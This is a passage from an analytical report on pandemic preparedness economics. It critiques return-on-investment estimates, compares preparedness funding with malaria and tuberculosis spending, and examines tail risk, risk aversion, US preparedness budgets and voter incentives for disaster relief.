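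McKinsey's figures also influenced which data the later costing used. Some countries in WHO and the World Bank's sample spent over 5% of their health budgets on preparedness, but the 2022 paper excluded them because a range of 1% to 3% agreed with McKinsey's review. McKinsey names the organisations that supplied its data but only briefly summarises the cost assumptions, and it describes its results as "high-level estimates with wide error bars".

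None of this shows that the requests are too high. Leaving out the countries that already spend the most probably makes the funding gap look larger than it is, but the G20 panel left out whole categories of need, which lowers its total. Brown and colleagues accept that the country estimates might be accurate.

McKinsey's *Not the last pandemic* (2020, updated May 2021) puts the cost of preparedness at $357 billion over ten years and predicts returns that are "large multiples" of that cost. The G20 panel used McKinsey's costings but not its prediction of returns. Brown and colleagues worked out that the panel's own multiples of 300 and 700 most likely come from an IMF estimate of what COVID-19 cost government budgets.

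McKinsey's return depends on three assumptions:

- A pandemic like COVID-19 happens once every 50 years.
- It causes $16 trillion of economic damage, a figure that comes from another McKinsey article of May 2020, a few months into the pandemic.
- The spending prevents enough of the damage to pay for itself.

The five parts of McKinsey's programme would together cost $22 billion to $37 billion a year once running. Including start-up costs, the total over fifty years would be about $1.1 trillion to $1.9 trillion before discounting. If the programme prevented one whole pandemic in that time, it would return $8 to $14 for each dollar spent. It would break even if it averted 7% to 12% of the damage from that pandemic.

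The result is much less impressive if pandemics are rarer. Brown and colleagues prefer Marani and colleagues' estimate that a pandemic like COVID-19 occurs once every 129 years. That rate lowers the expected damage over fifty years to $6.2 trillion, and the programme would have to avert 18% to 31% of it to break even.

Brown and colleagues accuse McKinsey of assuming that preparedness would eliminate the whole loss. This is a little unfair, since McKinsey claims in its caption that there is a clear return even if the spending "only partly mitigates the damage". That claim is correct on McKinsey's figures, but the chart includes no estimate of how much damage the spending would avert. The $16 trillion also leaves out the value of the lives lost, so it is less than the full cost of the pandemic.

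### What else the money could buy

A programme can have benefits greater than its costs and still be a bad choice if the same money would do more good elsewhere. Brown and colleagues consider the lack of any comparison with other uses of the money the main omission from the official reports. WHO and the World Bank wanted $10.5 billion a year from donors, which is over a quarter of all health aid in 2022 and nearly half of health aid before COVID-19. The G20 panel's request for $15 billion is 38% of the 2022 total.

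The table compares spending on malaria and tuberculosis with the $31.1 billion a year that WHO and the World Bank estimated for preparedness.

| Cause of death | Deaths a year | Spending a year | Spending per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 600,000 | $3.9 billion | $6,500 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.2 million | $5.8 billion | $4,800 |
| Pandemics, from Glennerster and colleagues' model | 240,000 (expected) | $31.1 billion (requested) | $130,000 |
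| Pandemics, from Madhav and colleagues' simulation | 2.5 million (expected) | $31.1 billion (requested) | $12,400 |

Even on the highest estimate of pandemic deaths, the requested preparedness funding is about twice as much per death as current spending on malaria. These averages don't give the cost of preventing one more death, which a health minister needs to know. They also leave out economic damage, which is a larger part of the case for preparedness than of the case for malaria control.

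Averaged over fifty years or more, malaria and tuberculosis kill more people than pandemics like COVID-19, as Brown and colleagues say. The two diseases kill nearly 2 million people every year, while such pandemics are rare. But Brown and colleagues sometimes make the comparison badly. They compare about 7 million reported COVID-19 deaths over four years with 20 million expected deaths from malaria and tuberculosis over ten. From 2020 to 2023, the two diseases killed roughly 8 million people, while WHO estimates that the pandemic caused 22.1 million excess deaths.

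The G20 High Level Independent Panel said in 2021 that money for preparedness should be new, and that it would be "short-sighted" to take it from work on poverty or other development priorities. The panel can't enforce that, and new money is less likely now that aid budgets are shrinking. Aid for basic health care fell by about a third between 2019 and 2020 while donors paid for the response to COVID-19.

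There is little sign so far that preparedness spending has displaced much other health spending. The Pandemic Fund's grants average about $300 million a year, less than 1% of health aid in 2022. Some of the requested spending would also help with existing diseases. For example, McKinsey's programme includes extending routine vaccination, and the G20 panel wanted new surveillance to build on systems that already track HIV, tuberculosis and malaria.

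The objection is strongest for the first few billion dollars. In 2021 the world spent $3.5 billion on malaria against a target of $7.3 billion. Closing that gap would take about a third of the $10.5 billion requested from donors for pandemic preparedness, and the benefits would begin almost at once.

### Did better-prepared countries lose fewer people?

COVID-19 was the first large test of the scores that officials use to measure preparedness. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, rates countries on how well they can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and on the strength of their health systems, their compliance with international norms and their exposure to biological risk. In WHO's Joint External Evaluations, outside experts assess a country's capacities in similar areas.

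Preparedness scores did poorly in early tests against COVID-19 outcomes. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020) found in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* that neither score was correlated with how quickly countries detected COVID-19 or with how many people died. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* concludes that the Global Health Security index failed most of the published tests, and cites six studies in which countries with higher scores had higher mortality.

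When the G20 panel made its request in 2021, it admitted in a footnote that the two sets of scores "have not been very useful predictors of individual country performance". It argued that the gaps they showed were still serious, since the average country scored only 40 out of 100 on the index.

Later studies give a more favourable picture. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, compared index scores with COVID-19 deaths per person in the main European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic the correlation was +0.52, so countries with better scores tended to have more deaths. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 it was −0.55.

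A correlation of −0.55 means the scores account for about 30% of the variation in death rates. Goldschmidt's sample is small, and the result depends on the date he stops counting. By July 2021 vaccination was well under way in Europe, so differences in how fast countries vaccinated may explain part of the change.

The strongest evidence for the index comes from *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, which compares countries while holding income constant. It corrects for two likely reasons for the early results, which are that better-prepared countries are better at counting deaths and tend to have older populations, who were more likely to die of COVID-19. The table gives the change in the death rate associated with each additional 10% on the index, 300 days after a country's first reported case.

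| Deaths counted | Death rate relative to a country 10% lower | Uncertainty interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported deaths | 1.03 | 0.93 to 1.14 |
| Adjusted for missing deaths | 0.93 | 0.83 to 1.04 |
| Adjusted for missing deaths and age | 0.90 | 0.81 to 1.00 |

After both adjustments, each 10% increase on the index was associated with about 10% fewer deaths. The association was stronger after 100 days, at 16%, and stronger still for the detection score, one component of the WHO evaluation, at 27%.

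Both adjustments are reasonable, and they explain how a useful index could have looked useless in 2020. But the evidence is still weak, because the interval at 300 days extends to no effect and the correction for missing deaths relies on estimates of how many each country missed. The smaller effect at 300 days also suggests that preparedness may have delayed some deaths rather than prevented them.

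Comparing countries can't establish that preparedness caused better outcomes, because well-prepared countries may have had other advantages, such as more competent governments. Brown and colleagues cite research by Ioannidis and colleagues that links high excess mortality to socioeconomic vulnerability, which laboratories and surveillance do little to reduce.

If the relationship is causal, a country that moved up by 20% would have about 19% fewer deaths, with a range from zero to 34%. That is well below the 75% saving the G20 panel assumed in its cautious case. The estimate also covers only deaths after a virus has begun to spread, so it does not show whether preparedness can stop a pandemic from starting. Brown and colleagues doubt that it often can, because respiratory viruses can travel a long way before anyone detects them. They also point out that early containment works best against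 less contagious diseases, which are the least likely to cause a pandemic.

### What faster vaccines would save

Economists who have modelled the benefits of faster vaccination directly have reached very different results. The largest return in the official literature comes from an Imperial College London model that WHO and the World Bank cited in 2022. In the model, each dollar the United States invests in preparedness returns $1,703 in health gains and $1,102 in economic gains.

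Brown and colleagues traced the assumptions to a talk by two of the modellers, Patrick Doohan and Katharina Hauck. The model assumes a pandemic every ten years that is equally likely to resemble COVID-19, the 1918 flu, SARS or the 2009 swine flu, so each type occurs about once every 40 years. On Marani and colleagues' curve, a pandemic like COVID-19 occurs once every 129 years and, on one estimate, one like 1918 occurs once every 877 years. The model also assumes that a vaccine is available after a year and ends transmission, and that preparedness determines how fast people receive it. The published returns compare this scenario with a pandemic that no one tries to slow down.

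The frequency of pandemics can't explain all of this return. Even if every type of pandemic were 22 times rarer, which is the correction for the 1918 flu, the combined return would still be over 100 to 1. The cost estimate looks just as doubtful. In the model, preparedness averts between 40 and 124 deaths per 100,000 people, depending on the country and its policies. At $7.2 million per American death, that is worth $2,900 to $8,900 per person, so a return of 1,703 to 1 implies that preparedness costs only about $2 to $5 per American. High-income countries spent $122 per person on preparedness and response in 2022. The model may count the benefits of preparedness over a whole pandemic but only a small part of its cost.

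The critics are right that COVID-19 vaccines did not end transmission, which Glennerster and colleagues partly allow for in their own model.

Von Agris and colleagues go further and question whether the vaccines saved many lives. They note that the original trials of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines found no reduction in deaths from all causes, and that excess mortality rose in the second and third years of the pandemic. Neither fact is good evidence for their view, because too few people died in the trials to reveal a difference, and the virus infected far more people in 2021 than in 2020. They correctly object that the usual estimate of over 14 million deaths prevented in the first year comes from a model, but they offer no better estimate.

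The World Bank's 2025 volume on preparedness reports mixed results on the value of faster vaccination. Glennerster, Che and colleagues find large gains from it, but the sensitivity test for Madhav and colleagues' simulation shows almost no effect on infections. The value of speed depends on whether the vaccine arrives before most people have caught the virus. In the Council of Economic Advisers' model, new infections peak in week 12 of a highly contagious influenza pandemic. The 100 Days Mission aims for a vaccine in about 14 weeks, and manufacturers would then need more time to produce the doses. Unless people slowed the spread in the meantime, most of the benefit would be lost.

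Von Agris and colleagues doubt that people in crowded, low-income cities could avoid contact for even 100 days. This is a serious objection to relying on vaccines alone in those places, but a much weaker one for countries that can keep infections down for a few months. New Zealand did so for longer, and von Agris and colleagues accept that keeping infections down until vaccines were widely available may have prevented some deaths.

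### How little a programme could avert and still pay

The table shows how much of the expected loss each programme would have to avert to cover its cost. The rows below the first use smaller estimates of the loss, applying one objection at a time. The annual cost of vaccine capacity is $5 billion for upkeep plus 4% interest on the initial $60 billion.

| Assumptions about losses | Expected loss a year | G20 panel's 2021 package ($34bn a year) | One Health programme (about $11bn a year) | Vaccine capacity (about $7.4bn a year) |
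|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glennerster and colleagues' first-year loss | $427bn | 8% | 3% | 2% |
| The average death counts for a third as much | $220bn | 15% | 5% | 3% |
| Also no lost schooling and half the lost output | $137bn | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Also pandemics half as frequent | $69bn | 49% | 16% | 11% |
| Only REPPARE's 19,000 deaths a year, at $1.3 million each | $25bn | Over 100% | 44% | 30% |

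The last row is too low because it leaves out COVID-19 and the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968. The second and third rows are harsh but defensible, since they make large allowances for the age of the victims and the cost of lockdowns. The fourth row holds only if future pandemics are rarer than they have been since 1945.

The vaccine programme does best. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, having the capacity ready averts about 6% more of the loss than waiting does. In the first three rows, that is enough to cover the programme's cost even if governments earn nothing from renting out the factories. In the fourth row, the programme pays only if rent covers at least about 45% of the cost, compared with the 70% assumed in the model.

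The G20 panel's package is harder to judge. On the first row's figures, it needs to avert 8% of the loss. If each 10% gain on the Global Health Security Index reduces deaths by 10%, a modest gain in every country would come close to that. On the third row's figures, the package needs to avert 25%, and the evidence for an effect that large is poor. No one has shown how much a given amount of spending would raise a country's score. If the true costs are double the estimates, every percentage in the table doubles.

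One Health spending has a low threshold in the first three rows, but its effect on pandemics is the least certain. It mainly aims to stop new diseases from reaching people, and the World Bank had no direct evidence of how often that would work. The spending would also reduce existing animal diseases that infect people, but that benefit isn't included in the table.

The economic case for preparedness is much weaker for the poorest countries, if they have to pay for it themselves, than for the world as a whole. Fan and colleagues put the cost of expected pandemic deaths in low-income countries at $7 billion a year, or around $10 per person for a population of roughly 700 million. The costing studies that WHO and the World Bank reviewed put the spending needed at $3 to $5 per person, so preparedness would have to avert 30% to 50% of that loss to break even.

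The return on preparedness is negative for milder pandemics. In Fan and colleagues' model, pandemics that kill fewer than 10 in every 10,000 people account for about 5% of expected deaths. If the same share applies in low-income countries, the expected loss from these deaths is about 50 cents per person a year, and lost income adds less than 20 cents. Spending $3 per person would then lose money even if it prevented all of these pandemics.

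This result depends on valuing a death in a low-income country at about $55,000. At the world average of $1.3 million, the expected loss is over $200 per person, and preparedness pays for itself if it averts about 2% of that loss. A finance minister in a poor country might reasonably use the lower value, since it reflects what citizens would give up for the protection. A donor that values lives equally would use the higher one and could justify paying for preparedness that the country would not buy. But it would also have to apply that value to the lives that more spending on malaria would save.

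## The case that an annual average understates the worst pandemics

Some critics think expected annual loss is too low, or the wrong measure, for an event that may come once in a century and kill tens of millions of people. They object that modellers leave out the most extreme pandemics before calculating the average, and that an average gives one enormous loss no more weight than many small losses with the same total.

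### How the cap affects the average

The tail exponent of a severity curve measures how quickly pandemics become rarer as they become deadlier. On the influenza curve that Fan and colleagues fitted before COVID-19, the exponent is 4/3, so a pandemic ten times as deadly is about 22 times rarer. Each tenfold increase in severity adds about half as much to the expected death toll as the one before it, so the total is finite. The variance, which measures how widely outcomes scatter around the average, is infinite for any exponent of 2 or less. Even a long record gives an unreliable average, because one pandemic can outweigh all the others.

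The curve that Glennerster and colleagues use has an exponent of only about 0.71, the inverse of its shape parameter of 1.41. Each tenfold increase in severity therefore adds nearly twice as much to the average as the one before, and the average is finite only because they cap severity at the 1918 level. The table shows how the expected toll changes with the cap, using their published parameters.

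| Cap, in deaths per thousand people a year | Deaths in a year at the cap | Return time of an epidemic at the cap | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7 (a lower estimate for 1918) | 45 million | 800 years | 170,000 |
| 17.8 (the cap they chose) | 140 million | 1,800 years | 240,000 |
| 100 | 790 million | 6,000 years | 420,000 |
| 1,000 (everyone) | 7.9 billion | 31,000 years | 850,000 |

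Raising the cap from the 1918 level to the whole population multiplies expected deaths by about 3.5. When Glennerster and colleagues removed the cap, the loss from deaths rose by a factor of only 2.5, apparently because they left out the remaining chance of an epidemic that kills everyone. About a third of expected deaths come from epidemics that reach the cap, wherever the modeller sets it.

Fan and colleagues' curve is much less sensitive to the cap on deaths. Raising a cap on their US curve from the same death rate to the death of the whole population adds only about a fifth to the expected deaths from severe pandemics.

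A fat tail also makes quiet periods misleading. On the capped curve, there is about a 60% chance that fifty years will pass without an epidemic as severe as COVID-19. In such a period, deaths would average about 34,000 a year, a seventh of the long-run figure. The low average that REPPARE calculated for the half-century before COVID-19 is therefore weak evidence that the expected loss is small.

### What risk aversion adds

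People will pay more than the expected loss to avoid a large risk because a dollar matters more to someone who has lost a lot. Economists usually model this with constant relative risk aversion, in which a single number, η, sets how fast the value of an extra dollar rises as consumption falls. At η = 3, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar worth eight times as much to them. Studies in finance and macroeconomics generally put η between 2 and 5.

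For a probability p of losing a share L of consumption, the certainty equivalent is:

sure loss = 1 − [(1 − p) + p(1 − L)^(1 − η)]^(1 ÷ (1 − η))

With p = 1%, L = 30% and η = 3, the bracket equals 0.99 + 0.01 × 2.04 = 1.0104. Raising that to the power −½ gives 0.9948, so the sure loss is 0.52% of consumption, compared with an expected loss of 0.30%.

| Share of consumption lost, with a 1% chance | Expected loss | Sure loss, η = 2 | Sure loss, η = 3 | Sure loss, η = 5 |
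|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.050% | 0.053% | 0.054% | 0.057% |
| 30% | 0.30% | 0.43% | 0.52% | 0.78% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.99% | 1.5% | 3.4% |
| 80% | 0.80% | 3.8% | 10% | 39% |

Risk aversion hardly matters for a moderate pandemic. COVID-19 cost an estimated 3.6% of world output a year, and with a coefficient of relative risk aversion (η) of 3, risk aversion adds only about 6% to the expected cost of a loss that size. If world consumption is roughly $100 trillion a year, a 1% chance of losing $10 trillion is as bad as a certain loss of about $117 billion, compared with an expected loss of $100 billion. Ignoring that difference would cause a smaller error than choosing the wrong discount rate.

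If a pandemic would cut consumption by half or more, the expected loss is a poor measure of the harm, and how much it understates the harm depends heavily on η, which no one knows precisely. The calculation also assumes that everyone loses the same share of consumption. If a pandemic ruined some people and left others untouched, risk aversion would matter even if the average loss were modest.

### Weitzman's argument

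In 2009 the Harvard economist Martin Weitzman combined the fat tail with risk aversion in an argument about climate change that he called the "dismal theorem". An analyst with limited data does not know how widely outcomes can vary, and allowing for that uncertainty makes the tail fatter than any single best estimate would. Under constant relative risk aversion, the harm grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. If the harm grows at least as fast as the probability shrinks, the expected harm is infinite, and a standard cost-benefit analysis would imply that society should give up almost everything to avoid the risk.

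The problem can appear in ordinary models. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) assumes that if a climate catastrophe occurs, the chance that less than a share z of consumption survives is z⁴. Each further tenfold fall in consumption is then 10,000 times less likely. At η = 5 it also does 10,000 times as much harm, so each step adds the same amount to expected harm and the total grows without limit. Expected harm from a climate catastrophe is therefore finite only if η is below 5. For pandemics, where the paper uses z⁵, η must be below 6.

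Weitzman did not conclude that society should spend without limit. The infinity disappears once the analyst bounds how bad the worst outcome can be, but the result then depends on that bound.

Expected pandemic losses are finite because deaths cannot exceed the population and each death counts for the same amount. But the choice of cap still changes Glennerster and colleagues' estimate of expected deaths several times over.

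### Why catastrophes can't be appraised one at a time

Governments usually appraise each risk separately. Martin and Pindyck show that this can give the wrong result when the losses, or the costs of preventing them, are large compared with the whole economy. They measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by willingness to pay, the largest share of consumption that society would give up permanently to avert it.

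Suppose two catastrophes will each halve future consumption, and η is 2. Society would pay up to 33% of its consumption to avert one of them if it were the only threat. It would pay up to 40% if the other remained, because people would be poorer in the future and would value what they had left more highly, an effect economists call background risk. To avert both, society would pay only 60%, less than the 80% that the two separate amounts add up to, because the first payment would make the second a greater sacrifice.

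Suppose that averting each one costs 35% of consumption. Averting either one passes an ordinary cost-benefit test on its own, since 40% is more than 35%. But society is better off averting only one than averting both.

Martin and Pindyck apply the method to seven threats, using numbers they describe as very rough. Their "mega-virus" strikes once in 50 years on average and does as much harm as a permanent 17% fall in consumption. Eliminating it would cost 2% of consumption a year, and society would pay 16% of consumption to do so at η = 2 and 31% at η = 4. Society would pay this much partly because Martin and Pindyck assume that losses are permanent and accumulate. But a later paper of theirs cites evidence that countries on average regain about half of the output they lose in an economic disaster.

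At η = 2, the amounts society would pay to avert each of the seven threats on its own add up to 46% of consumption, but it would pay only 34% to avert all seven together. It should avert five and accept the risk of earthquakes and a climate catastrophe. At η = 4, it should avert the climate catastrophe and accept the risk of bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes. It should avert pandemics in both cases.

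Comparing climate catastrophe with bioterrorism shows how expected annual loss can mislead. On Martin and Pindyck's numbers, the expected loss is 0.12% of consumption a year for bioterrorism and 0.08% for climate catastrophe. But the climate catastrophe is a tenth as likely and much worse when it happens. Society would pay about the same to avert either at η = 2, and more than twice as much to avert the climate catastrophe at η = 4.

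More risk aversion does not always mean more protection, however. If η, the measure of risk aversion, is high enough, the best policy in the model is to avert exactly one catastrophe, because people become unwilling to give up more consumption to avert a second.

These interactions matter less for the preparedness budgets that governments have considered. The $34 billion a year that the G20 panel wanted in 2021 is less than 0.05% of world output, and Martin and Pindyck accept that ordinary cost-benefit analysis works for a small number of projects that size. Background risk still raises the value of such a programme somewhat.

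### Counting deaths as well as consumption

The 2015 paper converts deaths into lost consumption using a rule of thumb that the death of 1% of the population is at least as bad as a 5% fall in everyone's consumption. *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2020) counts deaths directly. It sets the value of a statistical life (VSL) at seven times lifetime consumption, which at η = 2 makes a death as bad as an 88% fall in one person's consumption.

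In the low-risk case, a pandemic strikes every 50 years and kills 4% of the population, on average. At η = 3, society would permanently give up about 10% of its consumption to eliminate that threat. The figure is 18% if pandemics are twice as frequent and economic crises are also more frequent. About a third of the total comes from background risk, which here means the risk of severe recessions.

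The 4% is almost certainly a mistake. Martin and Pindyck describe it as roughly the US death rate in the 1918 pandemic, and cite another estimate of 6.5%. But that pandemic killed 675,000 Americans, about 0.65% of the population, so the 6.5% looks like a slip for 6.5 per thousand. With an average death rate of 0.65%, their formula gives a willingness to pay of about 1.8% of consumption instead of 10%. For the United States in 2018, that is roughly $250 billion a year, about thirty times the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. However, this is the most that society would pay to eliminate pandemics, which no programme can do.

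Their formula also does not depend on the shape of the tail, because its only input about pandemics is the expected share of people killed each year. A pandemic that kills 50 million people once a century counts the same as one that kills 500,000 every year. Using Fan and colleagues' estimated death rate of 0.2 per 10,000 for high-income countries, the formula gives about 0.3% of consumption, close to the 0.32% of income they reached by simple multiplication.

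The 2020 paper's headline figure is large because the assumed death toll is large, so the paper is weaker support for this case than the figure suggests. The 2015 paper does give extra weight to mass death, but only because it treats deaths as a loss of consumption that everyone shares.

Deaths that come together may be worse than the same number spread over time. This is partly an ethical question, but there is also a practical reason to think so, because a pandemic that killed a tenth of the population might destroy institutions that survivors depend on. In Glennerster and colleagues' model, lost output rises much more slowly than deaths, so the model does not allow for this possibility.

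### How far to trust the tail

Glennerster and colleagues capped severity because they did not trust the curve beyond the data. They note that the confidence intervals widen there, and that the curve must fail somewhere short of human extinction, though it is hard to know where. The uncapped curve implies an epidemic that kills everyone about once in 31,000 years. At that rate, humans would have had less than one chance in 10,000 of surviving the roughly 300,000 years they have existed. This is not decisive, because prehistoric people lived in scattered groups that an epidemic could not easily reach, but it is a good reason not to treat 850,000 deaths a year as a forecast.

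A cap at the 1918 level is also hard to defend as a true limit, because it rules out anything worse than the deadliest pandemic since 1600. The Black Death killed about 30% of Europe's population, although antibiotics can now treat plague. The historical data are also no guide to engineered pathogens. Glennerster and colleagues mention a higher estimate of deaths in Asia in 1918 that would roughly double the cap. Doubling it raises their expected annual loss from $712 billion to $836 billion, which is modest compared with the effect of removing the cap.

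Another objection is that economists derive the VSL from small risks and then apply it to disasters. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that their VSL implies the lives of all Americans are worth about $3,000 trillion in total, nearly four times the present value of US output over the next 40 years. People's wealth limits what they can pay to avoid a large risk. Martin and Pindyck cite a study that found a VSL of $8.4 million but estimated that people would pay only $447,000 to escape certain death.

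This objection has less force against an annual preparedness budget, because each person's annual risk is small even though the possible disaster is huge. On Glennerster and colleagues' capped curve, the average person's chance of dying in an epidemic in a given year is about 1 in 32,000. At $1.3 million per death, removing that risk is worth about $40 a year per person, which most people could pay.

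A more serious danger is that an unlimited tail will justify any spending. On the uncapped curve, the 1-in-31,000 chance of extinction alone adds about $330 billion a year to the expected loss, more than all the deaths in the capped model. A programme that reduced that chance by a tenth would be worth $33 billion a year, nearly enough to pay for the G20 panel's whole 2021 package. But no experiment or historical record could show whether a programme reduces the risk by a tenth, by a thousandth or not at all. Advocates of protection against any other conceivable extinction risk could make the same calculation, and the appraisal would no longer help a government choose which protection to fund.

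The worst pandemics add to the value of a programme only if it would still work in them. Including pandemics of every severity up to human extinction would raise Glennerster and colleagues' first-year loss from $427 billion to about $1.2 trillion, and the G20 panel's package would then break even by averting 3% of the loss instead of 8%. But that assumes the package would avert the same share of the loss in an extreme pandemic as in a moderate one. Vaccine factories need staff, power and supplies, and a pandemic much deadlier than that of 1918 could interrupt all three. If the package did nothing in such extreme pandemics, it would still have to avert 8% of the $427 billion loss to break even.

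## Why governments spent less than the estimates supported

Even the lower estimates of pandemic losses would have justified larger preparedness budgets than governments had before 2020. Officials may have underestimated the harm from pandemics because they never saw the estimates, did not believe them or counted only part of the loss. Or they may have accepted the estimates and still not funded preparedness. Better estimates would help mainly in the first case.

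### What governments spent

The United States has the most detailed budget record. In 2002, after the September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters, the federal government began giving yearly preparedness grants to state and local health departments and to hospitals. The grants cover hurricanes and terrorism as well as disease. *The Impact of Chronic Underfunding on America's Public Health System* (Farberman, McKillop and colleagues, 2020), a report from the advocacy group Trust for America's Health, gives the grants' early peaks and 2020 amounts. HSToday reported the 2016 amounts.

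| Programme | Early peak | 2016 | 2020 | Change from peak to 2020, after inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and local preparedness grants | $940 million (2002) | $651 million | $675 million | About −50% |
| Hospital Preparedness Program | $515 million (2004) | $255 million | $275.5 million | About −60% |

The decline was not quite steady. Figures in *Public Health Preparedness*, published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), show that grants to Alabama, Alaska and American Samoa all rose in 2005 and 2006, when H5N1 bird flu was spreading, and fell in 2007. That increase may be why *Strengthening US Public Health Preparedness and Response Operations* says state grants peaked in 2006 and have fallen 40% since.

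Congress mostly responded to later outbreaks with one-off emergency bills rather than larger regular grants. *Infectious Disease Threats* (2018), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, covers these two grant programmes and a third that pays for epidemiologists and laboratories. The three programmes awarded $21.2 billion from 2002 to 2017, of which $18.4 billion came from regular yearly budgets and $2.8 billion from emergency bills for H1N1 flu, Ebola and Zika. In 2016 the government took $44 million from preparedness funding to pay for the Zika response, according to Trust for America's Health's *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement (CDC)* (2018).

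Expectations for the state grants were low by 2019. The White House requested $675 million for 2020, the same as the year before. Trust for America's Health, an advocate for the programme, asked for $824 million in its *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Cooperative Agreement* (2019), which was less than the programme had received in 2002 even before adjusting for inflation.

On 5 March 2020, Congress approved $8.3 billion in emergency money for COVID-19, equal to twelve years of the state grants. Three weeks later it gave the health department's emergency fund another $27 billion, equal to forty years of those grants.

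Regular budgets rose somewhat after the pandemic. The CDC's core funding stayed between about $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021, before adjusting for inflation, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It rose in 2022 and 2023 and has been roughly flat since. The Trump administration proposed cutting it to $5.5 billion for 2027, though part of the cut would come from moving programmes to other agencies.

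WHO's budget for responding to outbreaks and crises fell from $469 million in 2012–13 to $228 million in 2014–15, when Ebola spread through West Africa. After that epidemic, WHO set up a contingency fund with a target of $100 million, which donors were slow to fill.

The apparent size of the shortfall depends on what counts as preparedness. The world spent $113 billion on preparedness and response in 2016 by the OECD's broad measure, while donors were giving at most $1 billion a year for core preparedness in poorer countries. The American grants fall between these extremes and show the trend better than the total.

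### "Panic and neglect"

*From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017) gave the pattern its usual name, "panic and neglect". The report, by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the World Bank had set up, describes governments that spend heavily during an outbreak and lose interest once it ends. The World Bank's press release for the report, *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), said the world was still doing too little to pay for the recommended measures. Dean Jamison, a member of the group, had helped produce the $570 billion loss estimate a year earlier, so at least one of the people making the estimates knew that budgets were not following them.

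The phrase "panic and neglect" describes the pattern but doesn't explain it or distinguish emergency spending from permanent funding. Emergency spending should rise during an outbreak, when there are patients to treat and contacts to trace, and fall when the outbreak ends. The failure is that so little of the money became permanent. *Reexamining Health-Care Coalitions in Light of COVID-19* describes the result for American hospitals, which improved briefly after each disaster and then steadily lost many of the gains. In one exception, Congress replaced expiring money for global health security with regular yearly funding in 2020, as Farberman and colleagues note.

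The World Bank itself tried to break the cycle with the Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility, a form of insurance that it created after the Ebola epidemic and launched in 2017. The Bank sold $320 million of bonds to investors and arranged another $105 million of cover through similar contracts. Donor governments paid the premiums. If an outbreak met set conditions, the investors would lose some or all of their money and poor countries would receive it.

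The conditions were too strict for the facility to be of much use. For Ebola, the insurance paid only if the disease killed at least 250 people and at least 20 of the deaths were in a second country. The epidemic that began in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2018 killed more than 2,200 people but hardly spread abroad, so the insurance paid nothing, although a separate cash fund did contribute. For COVID-19, the rules required a wait of twelve weeks and proof that cases were still growing. The facility paid about $196 million in April 2020, after the virus had reached nearly every country, an average of about $3 million for each of 64 countries. The Bank did not renew the facility.

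Even a better-designed version would have paid for response rather than preparedness, because a payout made after an outbreak begins comes too late to build the laboratory that should have detected it. The main financial innovation to come out of the Ebola epidemic therefore repeated the preference for response that the working group was criticizing.

### Do voters reward only relief?

Politicians may neglect preparedness because voters give them no credit for it. If so, spending on relief but not on preparedness would win votes, and budgets would favour relief.

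The best-known test uses natural disasters in the United States. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) combined data on federal spending, storm and flood damage, and votes in nearly all of the country's 3,141 counties for the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They estimated how the vote for the president's party changed with relief and preparedness spending over the previous three years. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so that a county's general wealth or politics would not distort the result.

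Raising disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person was associated with a gain of about 0.8 percentage points in the vote share of the president's party, or one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Budgets matched these incentives. From 1985 to 2004, relief spending averaged $3.05 billion a year and preparedness spending averaged $195 million.

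Healy and Malhotra also estimated what preparedness was worth. In their data, 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles went with 0.105% less damage in the next cycle. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million. The damage avoided per dollar is therefore:

(0.105% × $47.0 billion) ÷ (1% × $670 million) = $7.37

That covers a single four-year cycle. The benefit continues in later cycles, but they discount it by 4% a year and assume that the protection wears out by 6% a year. Over four years, those rates multiply up to 1.17 and 1.26, and the total over all future cycles is:

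$7.37 ÷ (1.17 × 1.26 − 1) ≈ $15

The $15 figure is much less certain than its frequent repetition suggests. Statistical error in the 0.105% reduction alone gives a range of roughly $3 to $27. The calculation also applies that reduction to damage in the whole country, though only 35% of counties had any preparedness spending in any one cycle. A 1% increase has no effect in a county that spends nothing, so the true return is probably lower. The $15 is also an average, and the next project may be less valuable than those already built. These problems don't make preparedness a bad investment. But the figure is for floods and storms, which return to the same places every few years, so it provides very little evidence about pandemics.

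The voting result is better supported, but its meaning is disputed. *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) reports strong support for prevention in surveys of 2,932 American adults in 2021 and 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% would prioritise prevention over relief and 20% would do the reverse. Respondents also rated hypothetical governors who had raised taxes and cut other programmes to pay for one or the other. Spending on prevention gained a governor 3.3 times as much support as spending on relief. The preference also held for public health disasters, and majorities of Republicans and of people who distrusted government said the federal government should have spent more to prepare for a pandemic like COVID-19.

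Some of that last answer must be hindsight. The survey's evidence on actual votes is also thin. Gilens and colleagues found eleven referendums on disaster preparedness that state legislatures had put to voters at general elections, all concerning natural disasters. Nine of them (82%) passed, and about eight would have passed at the 75% rate for such referendums on all subjects.

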